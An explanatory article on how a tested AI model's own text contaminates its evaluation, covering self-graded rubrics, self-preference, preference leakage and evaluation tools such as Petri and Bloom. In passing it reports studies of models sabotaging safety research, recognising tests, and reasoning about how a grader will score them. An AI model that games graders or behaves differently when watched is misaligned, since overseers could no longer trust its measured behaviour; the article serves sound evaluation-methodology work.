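# When a tested model writes part of its own evaluation: how its outputs contaminate later tests, and how separate writers and blinded graders prevent it

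## How a tested model's text gets back into its own evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks used to find out what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Ordinary code can grade tasks with one right answer, such as multiple-choice questions, but someone has to read and judge each reply to a request for legal advice, because many different replies could be acceptable.

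Evaluators increasingly use a second model to mark the tested model's answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, defines an automated evaluation as one scored without people directly judging individual answers. The guide argues that a model can mark far more answers than a panel of people can, and that it puts every system through the same procedure. Before the marking, models also write questions, condense background reading and draft marking criteria. If the model under test does some of this work, its own text becomes part of its test, and its score depends partly on that text.

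### The parts of a model-run evaluation

The *target model* is the model whose ability or behaviour the evaluators want to measure. A *generator*, which may be a model or a person, writes the test material, such as questions, scenarios, summaries, rubrics and answer keys. The *context* is all the text the target model receives before it answers, including any summary and earlier conversation turns. A *judge* is a model that scores or ranks the answers, and *grader* covers both judges and human raters. The grader works from an answer key or, where no single answer is right, from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking an answer. In tests that need a conversation, another model, the *simulator*, plays the other party, such as a customer or a patient.

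*Model Grading*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, documents the grading functions in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. To mark an answer, Inspect fills a template with the original question, the target model's answer and the criterion for that question, such as that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. It sends the filled template to the judge, with instructions to reason first and end with a letter for "correct" or "incorrect", and then extracts the last such letter. The judge sees only text, and whoever wrote the question and the criterion has already determined much of how the answer will be graded.

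Other systems give models far more of the work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring how often a model shows some behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, if available, some example conversations. A model reads these and writes an account of what to measure and why. Next, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the target model. A model then plays the user and simulates any software tools the target model calls, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge scores the transcript for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another judge writes a report on the whole batch. The tool passes the account from the first stage to the later stages as context to keep them on track,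 so a slant in that account can reach the scenarios, the conversations and the scores.

### Why one model does several of these jobs

Evaluators use models to write and score tests largely to save time and money. Human assessors need coordination, training and long hours of reading (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*), while a model can label documents almost at once. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) adds that new models reach the top of the scale on a fresh benchmark within months, and that people are slow and expensive at writing the next one. For some languages, a human-written test may not be feasible. A single model that writes the test and scores the answers can produce benchmarks on demand.

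*VERA-MH* (2026) evaluates how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. One model plays the user and another judges the conversation. The designers used models because asking people to pretend to be such users raises ethical questions, costs a lot and does not scale, and scripted conversations cannot adapt to the chatbot's replies.

The target model doesn't have to do any of this extra work. Another model would often be about as cheap and as fast, but evaluators often use the target model because it is already available. In Inspect, for example, if the evaluator names no judge and assigns no model to the grader's role, the software defaults to the model under evaluation, which then grades its own answers. An evaluator who wants an error message instead has to request one. In the benchmarks it released with Bloom, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator at every stage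 and also as one of the tested models. Anthropic had compared Opus 4.1's scores with human ones, which is a good reason to use it as a judge, but less of a reason to have it write the scenarios for its own test.

Software can make the separation easier. In Petri, a related tool, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios for a target model, and a judge scores the transcripts. In Petri's third version, Anthropic split the auditor and the target into components that users can adjust separately.

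### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know whether reading a long case file makes a model, A, more cautious in its advice. This example and all its numbers are invented. The file holds 300 pages of letters, inspection reports and payment records from a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. The team asks A to advise the tenant on the same questions under two conditions. In one, A can draw on the contents of the file. In the other, A gets a one-paragraph description of the dispute written by a member of the team.

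The 300-page file is expensive to use as a prompt, so the team has A summarise it in two pages and gives A the summary instead. The team also has A write twenty follow-up questions that the tenant might ask, draft a rubric for caution, and grade every reply from 1 to 10. Each decision saves somebody a day's work. The replies average 7.5 with the summary and 5.5 without it, and the team concludes that long files make A cautious.

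The conclusion may be right, but A's text has entered the evaluation through the questions, the context and the grading, and any of these could have changed the results.

A's twenty questions reflect what A treats as worth asking. If A tends to frame disputes in terms of what could go wrong, many of its questions will resemble "What do I risk if I stop paying rent?", which almost any adviser would answer cautiously. In a test of ability, a model may write questions on topics and in wording it handles well, and so gain an advantage over models that did not write them. This advantage is called *generator self-bias*.

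**Context.** When A condenses the 300-page file to two pages, it selects what to include. Suppose the file contains four warnings from a housing officer, scattered among hundreds of routine documents, and A gives them half the summary. When A later advises the tenant, a full page of its context is about the warnings. The team has then measured the effect of a short text by A instead of the long file it meant to test. A's earlier answers can also affect its later ones. If the twenty questions run in a single conversation, A's reply to the first is part of its context for the second. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, use the term *context pollution* for errors, invented facts or quirks of style that carry over from a model's earlier responses into its later ones. In one of their set-ups, the tested model also writes summaries that it later reads,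 but these condense chatbot answers from logs of real conversations, and their effect was part of what the researchers were studying.

**Grading.** A writes both the rubric and the scores for its own replies. If the rubric gives points for advising the tenant to see a lawyer, and A adds that advice to nearly everything it writes, its replies earn points for a habit. A judge may also rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants, a tendency known as *self-preference*. When scoring caution, A may accept its own stock phrases as caution where a housing lawyer would see boilerplate.

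The routes can also combine. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web content more prominent in AI-written search answers, says the risk is greatest when the same model rewrites the content, generates the response and assigns the score. The setup of the team in the example is very close to this.

### Own-output contamination and circularity

*Own-output contamination* occurs when text by the target model, or by a close relative, becomes part of the test material or its grading and distorts the result. The relative might be another model from the same developer or one that learned from the target model's outputs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems that use a model's own output to improve it often use one model family both to generate data and to evaluate it.

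An evaluation is *circular* when the thing being measured helped to set the measure. Circularity describes how the evaluators arranged the test, so it differs from contamination, which is damage to the result. A circular evaluation can still come out roughly right, by luck or because the target model contributed little. Circularity can also be unintentional. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on generating question-and-answer pairs for grading reports, warns that it can arise when two parts of an evaluation happen to use the same underlying model or a similar prompt.

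Dietz and colleagues illustrate circularity with an extreme case from search engine evaluation. BM25 is a long-established formula that ranks documents by how well their words match a query. A common measure of a ranking is precision at ten, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. People ordinarily decide which documents are relevant, but suppose the evaluators instead define the relevant documents as BM25's own top ten. BM25 then scores ten out of ten on every query, whatever it retrieved. A better search engine that replaces four of those documents with more useful ones scores six out of ten. The measure can't detect an improvement on BM25, because it counts any document outside BM25's top ten as irrelevant.

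Dietz and colleagues say nobody would accept that as a test of search quality, but they allow an exception for limited purposes such as making a system more efficient. An engineer who wants a faster program that returns the same results as BM25 can properly use BM25's results as the standard, since the goal is to match them. Whether a circular measure is acceptable depends on what the evaluators want to find out.

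Model-run evaluations are rarely as circular as the BM25 case. A wrote the questions about the tenancy, but it still has to answer them, and its summary contains much of the file. How much each route changes the result therefore has to be measured separately, by experiment.

### Two neighbouring problems

Own-output contamination is easy to confuse with *training-data contamination*, which is what most people in the field mean by "contamination". *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) defines the latter as the inclusion of benchmarks in pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. A model trained on the test may recall answers instead of working them out. Dietz and colleagues also list this problem separately from circularity. In the tenancy example, if A had written all twenty questions this morning, they could not be in any training data, but A's authorship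 would matter just as much.

The two kinds of contamination therefore need different remedies, which can conflict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk from training data, but this doesn't change who wrote them. New questions also help against training leaks, and the quickest way to get them is to have a model write them. Anthropic says it built Bloom partly because tests leak into training sets. If the target model writes the new questions, they can remove training-data contamination but introduce own-output contamination.

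*Ordinary judge error* is the other related problem. A judge with inaccurate information about tenancy law will misgrade replies on the subject, no matter which model wrote them. Such errors can look like self-preference. Suppose model A, as the target, wrongly answers that a tenant may always withhold rent over a broken boiler. As judge, it marks that answer correct and marks down a rival that gets the law right. Yet A might have favoured the wrong answer even if the rival had given it and A had given the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise this objection to earlier work on self-preference. On questions that the judge itself fails, a verdict for its own model may reflect the quality of the judge and have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Using a judge that is accurate on tenancy law would fix the error in this example,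 but hiding which model wrote each answer would not.

### What can go wrong with the result

The simplest harm is a **wrong absolute score**. The team reports that A's caution is 7.5 when an independent rubric and grader would have put it at 6.5. This matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Bloom counts a conversation as showing the behaviour if the judge scores it 7 or more, and reports the share of conversations that do. A judge that scores one point too high turns every 6 into a 7, so a small bias in the scores can become a large one in the reported share.

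If the team cares only about the difference between its two conditions, generous scoring caused by the questions and the rubric doesn't matter as long as it affects both conditions equally. But if A's questions invite so much caution that every reply scores near 10, they could hide a real difference. The summary exists only in the long-file condition, so its slant raises only that condition's average and could account for the entire two-point gap.

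**A wrong ranking of models** requires an error that affects the models differently. Suppose the team adds a second model, B, to see which gives better advice. If A's questions are easier than a tenant's real ones by the same amount for both models, both scores are too high but their order is correct. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), whose reference answers come from a model, argues similarly that mistakes in those answers affect all models equally and so do not distort the rankings. It adds that its generator, target models and judges share no training pipeline.

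The argument depends heavily on that separation. If A had written the answer key, the key would contain A's errors, and A would earn marks for repeating them while B lost marks for correct answers. Even a key from an outside generator can treat models unequally, because a wrong entry takes a deserved mark from a strong model but doesn't affect a weak model that would have missed the question anyway. Rankings do allow comparison across measures with different scales, which is why Xu and colleagues define a model's bias towards itself in terms of rank.

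The remaining harm is **a trait that appears to strengthen from one round to the next**. Suppose the team repeats its test every month, and each time A updates the summary by condensing the old one and its own latest replies. The replies contain more warnings than the file does, so the new summary contains more warnings than the old one, and the next replies contain more still. A's caution score rises from 7.5 to 8.0 to 8.4. On a chart, this looks like a model growing more timid, or like proof that long exposure to a case has a cumulative effect. But A is the same model in every round, and only the text it receives, which it wrote itself, has changed.

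Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied chains like this, in which each model receives a text, produces a new version and passes it on. They worry that a bias too small to notice in any single output may grow along the chain. But Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, report that repeated processing can make text more or less varied, depending on the starting sentence and on temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are. Whether the warnings accumulate, level off or fade depends on how much of its own text A gets back in each round and on what A does with it. The team cannot tell which is happening from the rising scores alone. It could rerun the third round with a summary by someone other than A and see whether the score stays at 8.4.

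## Listing who writes each part of the evaluation

To rerun a round with somebody else's summary, the team has to know that A wrote the original. People easily lose track of this because evaluation software produces a lot of text that nobody on the team asked for or reads. So before running the test, the team should list every piece of text in it and note who wrote each piece, who edited or selected it, and who will read it.

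### The table for the tenancy test

In the invented tenancy example, the list shows that A and A-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, shaped more of the evaluation than the team remembered. Someone asked A to tidy the wording of the adviser's instructions. A-mini cut the questions from thirty to twenty by removing those it rated unrealistic. It also plays the tenant whenever a reply needs a response, and makes up the search results when A looks up a point of law. When a conversation gets long, the software has A summarize the earlier turns. As judge, A writes notes on the first ten replies and reads those notes before marking the rest.

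Bold type marks each cell where A or A-mini did the writing, editing or selecting.

| Text | Writer | Editor or selector | Readers | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case file, 300 pages | Tenant, landlord, officials | Team | A, as summariser | Long file |
| Two-page summary | **A** | Nobody | A, as adviser | Long file |
| One-paragraph description | Team member | Nobody | A, as adviser | Short description |
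| Adviser's instructions | Team member | **A** | A, as adviser | Both |
| Twenty questions | **A** | **A-mini** | A, as adviser and judge | Both |
| Tenant's responses | **A-mini** | Nobody | A, as adviser and judge | Both |
| Legal search results | **A-mini** | Nobody | A, as adviser and judge | Both |
| Replies to the tenant | **A** | Nobody | A, as adviser and judge; A-mini | Both |
| Condensed earlier turns | **A** | Nobody | A, as adviser | Both |
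| Rubric | **A** | Team member | A, as judge | Both |
| Judge's notes | **A** | Nobody | A, as judge | Both |
| Scores | **A** | Nobody | Team | Both |

A or A-mini wrote nine of the twelve texts, and A reworded a tenth. A has to write the replies, since the team is testing them, but somebody else could have written the other eight of those nine.

The team can use the last column to decide which text to replace first. A's summary is the only marked text that appears in only one of the two conditions, so if the team can replace just one text, it should replace the summary. It can replace the questions and the rubric later, unless it also wants to report A's caution as a standalone score.

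The team member listed in the editor column corrected two criteria in the rubric, but A chose the rest, so the rubric is still mostly A's. Selection is harder to spot than editing, because nobody can tell from the twenty surviving questions what the other ten were like. A colleague listed in the writer column may have used a chatbot to draft questions, so the team should ask which one, if any.

### Text that people overlook

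In the auditing tool Petri, one model, the auditor, simulates a scenario for another, the target. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's documentation, describes an audit that starts from a few sentences telling the auditor to play a user near the start of a manic episode. The auditor then writes the target's standing instructions, all the user's messages, and results from software tools that don't exist, while the target writes only its replies.

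Those replies can still affect what the target reads next. The auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. This removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's. If the target refused to help plan a reckless trip, the auditor can then make a milder request worded to get past that refusal. A table listing only the text in the target's context would miss this influence, so the team should also list what the auditor and the judge read.

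Some entries come from default settings. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Petri automatically compacts the auditor's context when it overflows, which makes it less faithful to the transcript. An optional filter scores the auditor's messages for realism, using the auditor's model unless the user chooses another. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that if a message scores as implausible, the filter triggers a rewrite before the target sees it. The target may therefore read a second draft shaped by a model that the user didn't choose for filtering.

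Bloom has a similar entry at the end of its process. According to Gupta and colleagues, the second judge writes its report on the batch from the first judge's scores and summaries. It therefore has little chance of restoring anything the summaries leave out.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the scenarios and instructed it to look for misalignment. It made some harmless control tasks more provocative, which changed what those tasks measured. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to train the model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, which target models sometimes refused. If the researchers hadn't read the transcripts, they could have attributed those refusals to the original task.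 They removed the instruction to look for misalignment in a later set of scenarios.

The simulator in that study also selected text. It often rolled a conversation back when the target refused or remarked that it might be in a test, and some of the results counted only the last branch. Souly and colleagues point out that the simulator may have settled on a branch where the target was suspicious but the simulator failed to notice. They expect the effect to be small with current models. Still, Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four targets, and in those runs the same model produced the remarks and decided which branch to keep.

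### Why a different model name is not enough

Once the team has filled in the table, it can assign another model to each marked cell, but a different name doesn't guarantee a separate model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's behaviour. They differ only in their safeguards. A team that tested Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 as judge would therefore be using the same model to grade its own outputs.

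When a safety filter triggers in Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, can answer instead, so replies collected under one name may come from two or three models.

More often, the names belong to different models from one *family*, the related models of a single developer. *First audit*, a tutorial for an earlier version of Petri, has a sample command with Claude Sonnet 4 as auditor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet as target and Claude Opus 4 as judge. That is fine for learning the software, but in an evaluation all three would need a mark.

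*Lineage* is broader than family because it also covers models trained on another model's outputs. Two models from competing companies can be related this way without their names showing it.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much lineage can affect a score. Developers often train a model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, its teacher. The teacher writes none of the test, so it wouldn't appear in the team's table. But the student can pick up the teacher's style, and a judge related to the teacher may give that style higher scores. The researchers call this preference leakage. They distinguish three relationships: the judge and teacher are the same model, one descends from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or both belong to the same family.

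In the main experiment, three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training because instruction-trained versions might already have picked up another teacher's habits. The three teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs, on two public sets of open-ended questions with 500 and 805 items.

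The preference leakage score compares a student's results under two judges. Let *W* be the share of comparisons the student wins when its own teacher judges, *V* the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges the same answers, and *M* the average of *W* and *V*. The student's score is (*W* − *M*) / *M*, and the pair's score is the average of the two students' scores. If each student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, *M* is 50% and the pair's score is 20%.

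With Mistral as the student model, the pair taught by GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%. If the two students were evenly matched, each won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. The same teachers gave a score of 27.9% with Qwen as the student. Llama and Gemini gave 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen, but the scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

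That last result is hard to interpret because the score is zero whenever both judges give a student the same win rate. This could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the two judges have similar preferences. If GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the style of GPT-4o's student, the score wouldn't show it.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

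| Judge's relationship to the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying for anyone who relies on names. In those tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, which the researchers used to train another Mistral. This final student was not trained directly on the judge's answers and came from a different developer than the judge, yet the score hardly fell. The 2.8% in the bottom row is more reassuring, though the judges in that test were older models. If they were also worse at telling answers apart, their verdicts would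 be closer to random, which would also lower the score.

The score depended heavily on how the student learned. Training it on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on the teacher's answers themselves, lowered the score to 5.2%. With no training and just four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7%. So in the tenancy test, a judge probably wouldn't favour A just because A had read a page or two written by a model from that judge's family, although the page could still change A's advice.

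Preference leakage is difficult to detect. Judges asked to recognise their own students' answers did no better than guessing, so asking a judge to disclose a conflict of interest wouldn't help. However, a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also rose with the share of teacher-written training data, with no clear threshold below which the data was safe.

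Evidence from real rankings is much more limited. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, while LMArena ranks models by people's votes. Three Vicuna models that Li and colleagues treat as GPT-4's students ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. But three models is a very small sample, and the two rankings differ in more than their judges.

The team should add lineage to the table: each model's developer and series, what it was trained from, and any known teachers. Many of these entries will be "unknown". For example, the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data, but doesn't name those models in its description. The team can still use a judge whose lineage is unknown, but shouldn't record it as "unrelated". Unknown lineage matters more when the judge grades advice than when it grades arithmetic,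 since the researchers found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones.

### How Petri and Bloom assign the roles

Petri and Bloom both let users assign a different model to each role. Petri's roles are the auditor, the target, the judge and an optional realism filter. The current version of Bloom, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, adds a role for the model that writes the scenarios. That model also writes part of the rubric, because the same step produces the dimensions on which the judge will score. The sample commands use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the scenarios and act them out, and an OpenAI model as the target.

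Neither tool prevents the overlaps. The Petri documentation recommends a strong reasoning model as auditor, because a weak one is the most common cause of disappointing audits, and the strongest available model as judge, because weaker judges give noisier scores. This advice is sensible, but it covers only strength and cost, not lineage. One of the documentation's examples tests six models at once, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also the auditor, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is also the judge.

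The documentation suggests comparing scores between runs instead of trusting absolute numbers, since a judge is fairly consistent when it uses one rubric. That works if the judge is equally strict with every target. In the six-model example, any leniency towards Claude models would affect the scores of the three Claude targets but not the three OpenAI targets, so comparing the scores wouldn't remove the bias.

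For the results published with Petri's second version, Anthropic spread the roles across more models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target on 181 scenarios, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also targets, so each produced a third of the scores it received. Averaging reduces any resulting bias but doesn't remove it. Anyone with the scores can easily check for this bias by leaving out the scores a target gave itself and seeing whether its position changes.

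Gupta and colleagues report that the choice of model affects Bloom's evaluations. When various models wrote questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, they kept the scenarios and judge the same and changed only the simulator. One target had instructions to grow steadily more peppy as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as simulator, it scored about one point higher than the ordinary version of the same model. With the other simulators, the gap was around six points. A team that changed simulators between two rounds could easily mistake a difference of that size for a change in the target.

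Claude Opus 4.1 was the best simulator at bringing out these planted habits, which is a reason to use it. But the targets in these tests were Claude models and Opus 4.1 was also the judge, so the results don't show whether it would do as well with other developers' models or a different judge.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Independent maintenance helps with the design of the tool and its built-in scenarios, but who writes the text in a particular run still depends on the models the user picks.

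Published evaluations vary in how easily a reader could reconstruct the table. Souly and colleagues make it fairly easy by naming Sonnet 4.5 as the simulator throughout, and they say they chose it because it did best in an informal comparison. The targets were Sonnet 4.5 itself, two other Claude models and GPT-5, so three of the four were the simulator or its relatives. The main question was whether any model had sabotaged the research. A model flagged transcripts, and people reviewed a sample of those and found that all were false alarms. This review checked the flags, but was less of a check on the scenarios that Sonnet 4.5 simulated.

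Anthropic's system card also names the models that did particular jobs. Opus 4.8 labelled training transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about how a grader would score it. Mythos 5 read a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and gave an opinion on its fairness, adding that it was "a different model from the ones this system card evaluates". That is true, but Mythos 5 is an earlier model from the same developer, so it would still get a mark in the team's table. The shared developer would matter less for labelling whether a transcript mentions a grader than for judging fairness.

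### When the target model belongs in a second role

Sometimes the overlap is deliberate and correct. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether the models they tested could tell a test from real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. They showed each model two transcripts of coding work, one from staff at the institute using Claude Code and one from a simulation, and asked which was more likely to be a test. In another version, they loaded a single transcript into the model's context as if the model had just taken part in it, and asked whether it had been in an evaluation.

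The target has to be the judge here because its own suspicion could spoil the test. A person, or a model from another developer, might be convinced by a simulation that the target recognizes at once. On ordinary coding tasks, the best of the models identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet 4.5 also rated the institute's simulations as less test-like than those from the original Petri in 74% of comparisons.

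The authorship table is useful even for this experiment. Each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced, while all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5. So for every model except Sonnet 4.5, the two transcripts in a pair differed in author as well as in realism. The 62% figure is for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, which may have been responding partly to the difference in authorship.

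For each marked cell, the team can ask whether it wants to measure the model's own view or is using that view as a substitute for judging quality. The team has to ask A whether it believes the tenancy file is genuine, but somebody else should check whether A's summary is faithful to the 300-page file. Somebody else should also judge how cautious A's advice was.

One of Bloom's benchmarks contains both cases. It measures whether a model favours itself when it is supposed to choose neutrally, for instance between several abstracts for a research paper, one of which carries the model's own name. The target must make the choice, because that choice is the behaviour under test. A judge then scores whether the choice was biased, and the judge's view is a stand-in. In the published results, the judge was Opus 4.1, which had access to each target's identity and was also one of the targets.

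A good reason for one overlap doesn't justify overlaps in the cells around it. Suppose the team has A choose the more realistic of two drafts for every message from the tenant, and then asks A how realistic the finished conversation seems. The team still wants to know what A finds suspicious, but A has already rejected the drafts it found less realistic, so its rating will be higher partly because of its own choices. The team would need to have another model choose the drafts in the same way, and then ask A to rate the conversation.

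## Preparing test questions and answer keys

In the tenancy test, A wrote the questions and A-mini chose which ones to keep. Those questions ask for advice, so they have no answer key. Suppose the team also wants to know whether A gets the law right, so it adds 100 multiple-choice questions on tenancy law. To save time, it has A write them and mark the correct options. Both the questions and the key can now favor A, and the key is the bigger problem.

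### Measuring the advantage

A high score on its own questions wouldn't prove that A had an advantage, because the questions could be easy for everyone. In *UniCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.6% of the problems it had written and 56.6% of those that o4-mini had written. GPT-5, which wrote neither set, also did 4.8 points better on DeepSeek-R1's problems, so nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's five-point gap came from its own problems being easier.

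Writing questions from the same source material doesn't guarantee equal difficulty either. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote 300 questions from the same 100 texts. GPT-6-sol, which belongs to neither family, scored 89.0% on Qwen-Plus's questions and 84.3% on Opus 5.5's, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for difficulty by comparing each model with a group of reference models. They divide the model's accuracy on a test by the group's average accuracy on the same test, and call the result relative performance. A model that gets 66% when the group averages 60% has a relative performance of 1.1. The model's self-bias is then:

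self-bias = relative performance on its own test − relative performance on a human-made test

If the same model has a relative performance of 1.0 on the human-made test, its self-bias is 0.1.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests and took all seven models' tests. The human-made tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. When the group averages 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about six percentage points.

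The human-made tests are an imperfect baseline because models may have seen them in training. Some models did worse on most of the model-written tests than on the human-made ones. Yuan and colleagues checked statistically for leaked test questions and found significant signs of them for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such leaks make the two averages rough. A model that has already seen MATH scores too high on it, which makes its self-bias look smaller. Self-bias looks larger for a model that hasn't seen MATH, because leaks raise the scores of the reference models.

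### Why wrong answers in the key matter most

Yuan and colleagues looked for three causes of self-bias and measured each by changing one part of a test. To measure the effect of style, they had a model rewrite human questions in its own words and kept the human answer key. For question domain, they let the model choose what to ask but had someone else rewrite the questions and supply the answers. For wrong labels (wrong answers in the key), they kept the human questions and had the model write the key.

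| Cause | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |

The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 versus 0.103 in mathematics) because the experiments measured them separately and they overlap. The percentages are shares of that larger sum.

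Ideally, a person would have rewritten and answered the questions in the domain experiment, but hiring people for so many questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it. Its answers also contain errors. If GPT-4o, from the same developer, makes some of the same errors, part of the measured domain effect will actually be a wrong-label effect. The wrong-label figures don't depend on o3-mini's answers because MATH and MMLU-Pro come with human answer keys.

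The 100 questions on tenancy law show why wrong labels have such a large effect. Suppose A's key is wrong on 12 of them, which is realistic because o3-mini judged about 12% of the labels in the seven models' tests to be wrong. Suppose also that A and its rival B are equally good, and that each would score 82 with a correct key.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 88 questions with a correct key | 80 | 72 |
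| Correct answers on the 12 questions with a wrong key | 2 | 10 |
| Answers that match A's wrong key on those 12 | 9 | 1 |
| True score | 82 | 82 |
| Score with A's key | 89 | 73 |

A gains seven points by repeating the mistakes in its own key, and B loses nine for correct answers that the key marks wrong. The average score with A's key is 81, so A's relative performance is 89 / 81, or 1.10, and its self-bias is 0.10. Familiar wording or a favourite topic has a weaker effect. It can help A with questions it would otherwise narrowly miss, but it doesn't cause B's correct answers to be marked wrong.

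Yuan and colleagues also prove that models match their own labels more often on average. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model writes the label and later answers the question independently, the probability of a match is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)² over all the answers. Let *E*₁ be the average of this probability over *T* models, and *E*₂ the average when a randomly chosen member of the group writes the label. Then:

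*E*₁ − *E*₂ = (1 / 2*T*²) × the sum of [*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*)]² over all pairs of models *i*, *j* and all answers *y*

A sum of squares can't be negative, so *E*₁ is at least as large as *E*₂. The two are equal only if every model gives each answer with the same probability.

This holds for the group's average but not for every member. A model that picks the right option 60% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% of the time matches its own label 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It would match a label from a model that is always right 60% of the time. Models that make the same mistakes every time gain the most from writing their own keys.

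Related models can gain as well. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from 71 models and used one model's answers as the key for the others. This raised the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer, and lowered the scores of stronger models, because models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three wrong options. A key from A-mini would therefore still favour A.

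### Self-bias without an answer key

Xu and colleagues studied translation tests that had no answer key, so wrong labels couldn't explain an advantage on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each translation direction, and all three models translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from.

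For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from 1 (best) to 3. They defined a model's bias as its average rank on its own test minus the mean of its average ranks on the other two models' tests. A negative bias means the model ranks better on its own test than on the others. For example, if Claude's average rank is 1.1 on its own test and 1.6 across the other two, its bias is −0.5.

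In one version of the experiment, the models only wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, a separate program for rating translations, scored the results. In the other version, the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations.

| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

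Claude's bias grew about sixfold when it also acted as the judge, which suggests that self-preference was the main cause of its bias. GPT-4.1's bias hardly changed, so most of its advantage may have come from the texts.

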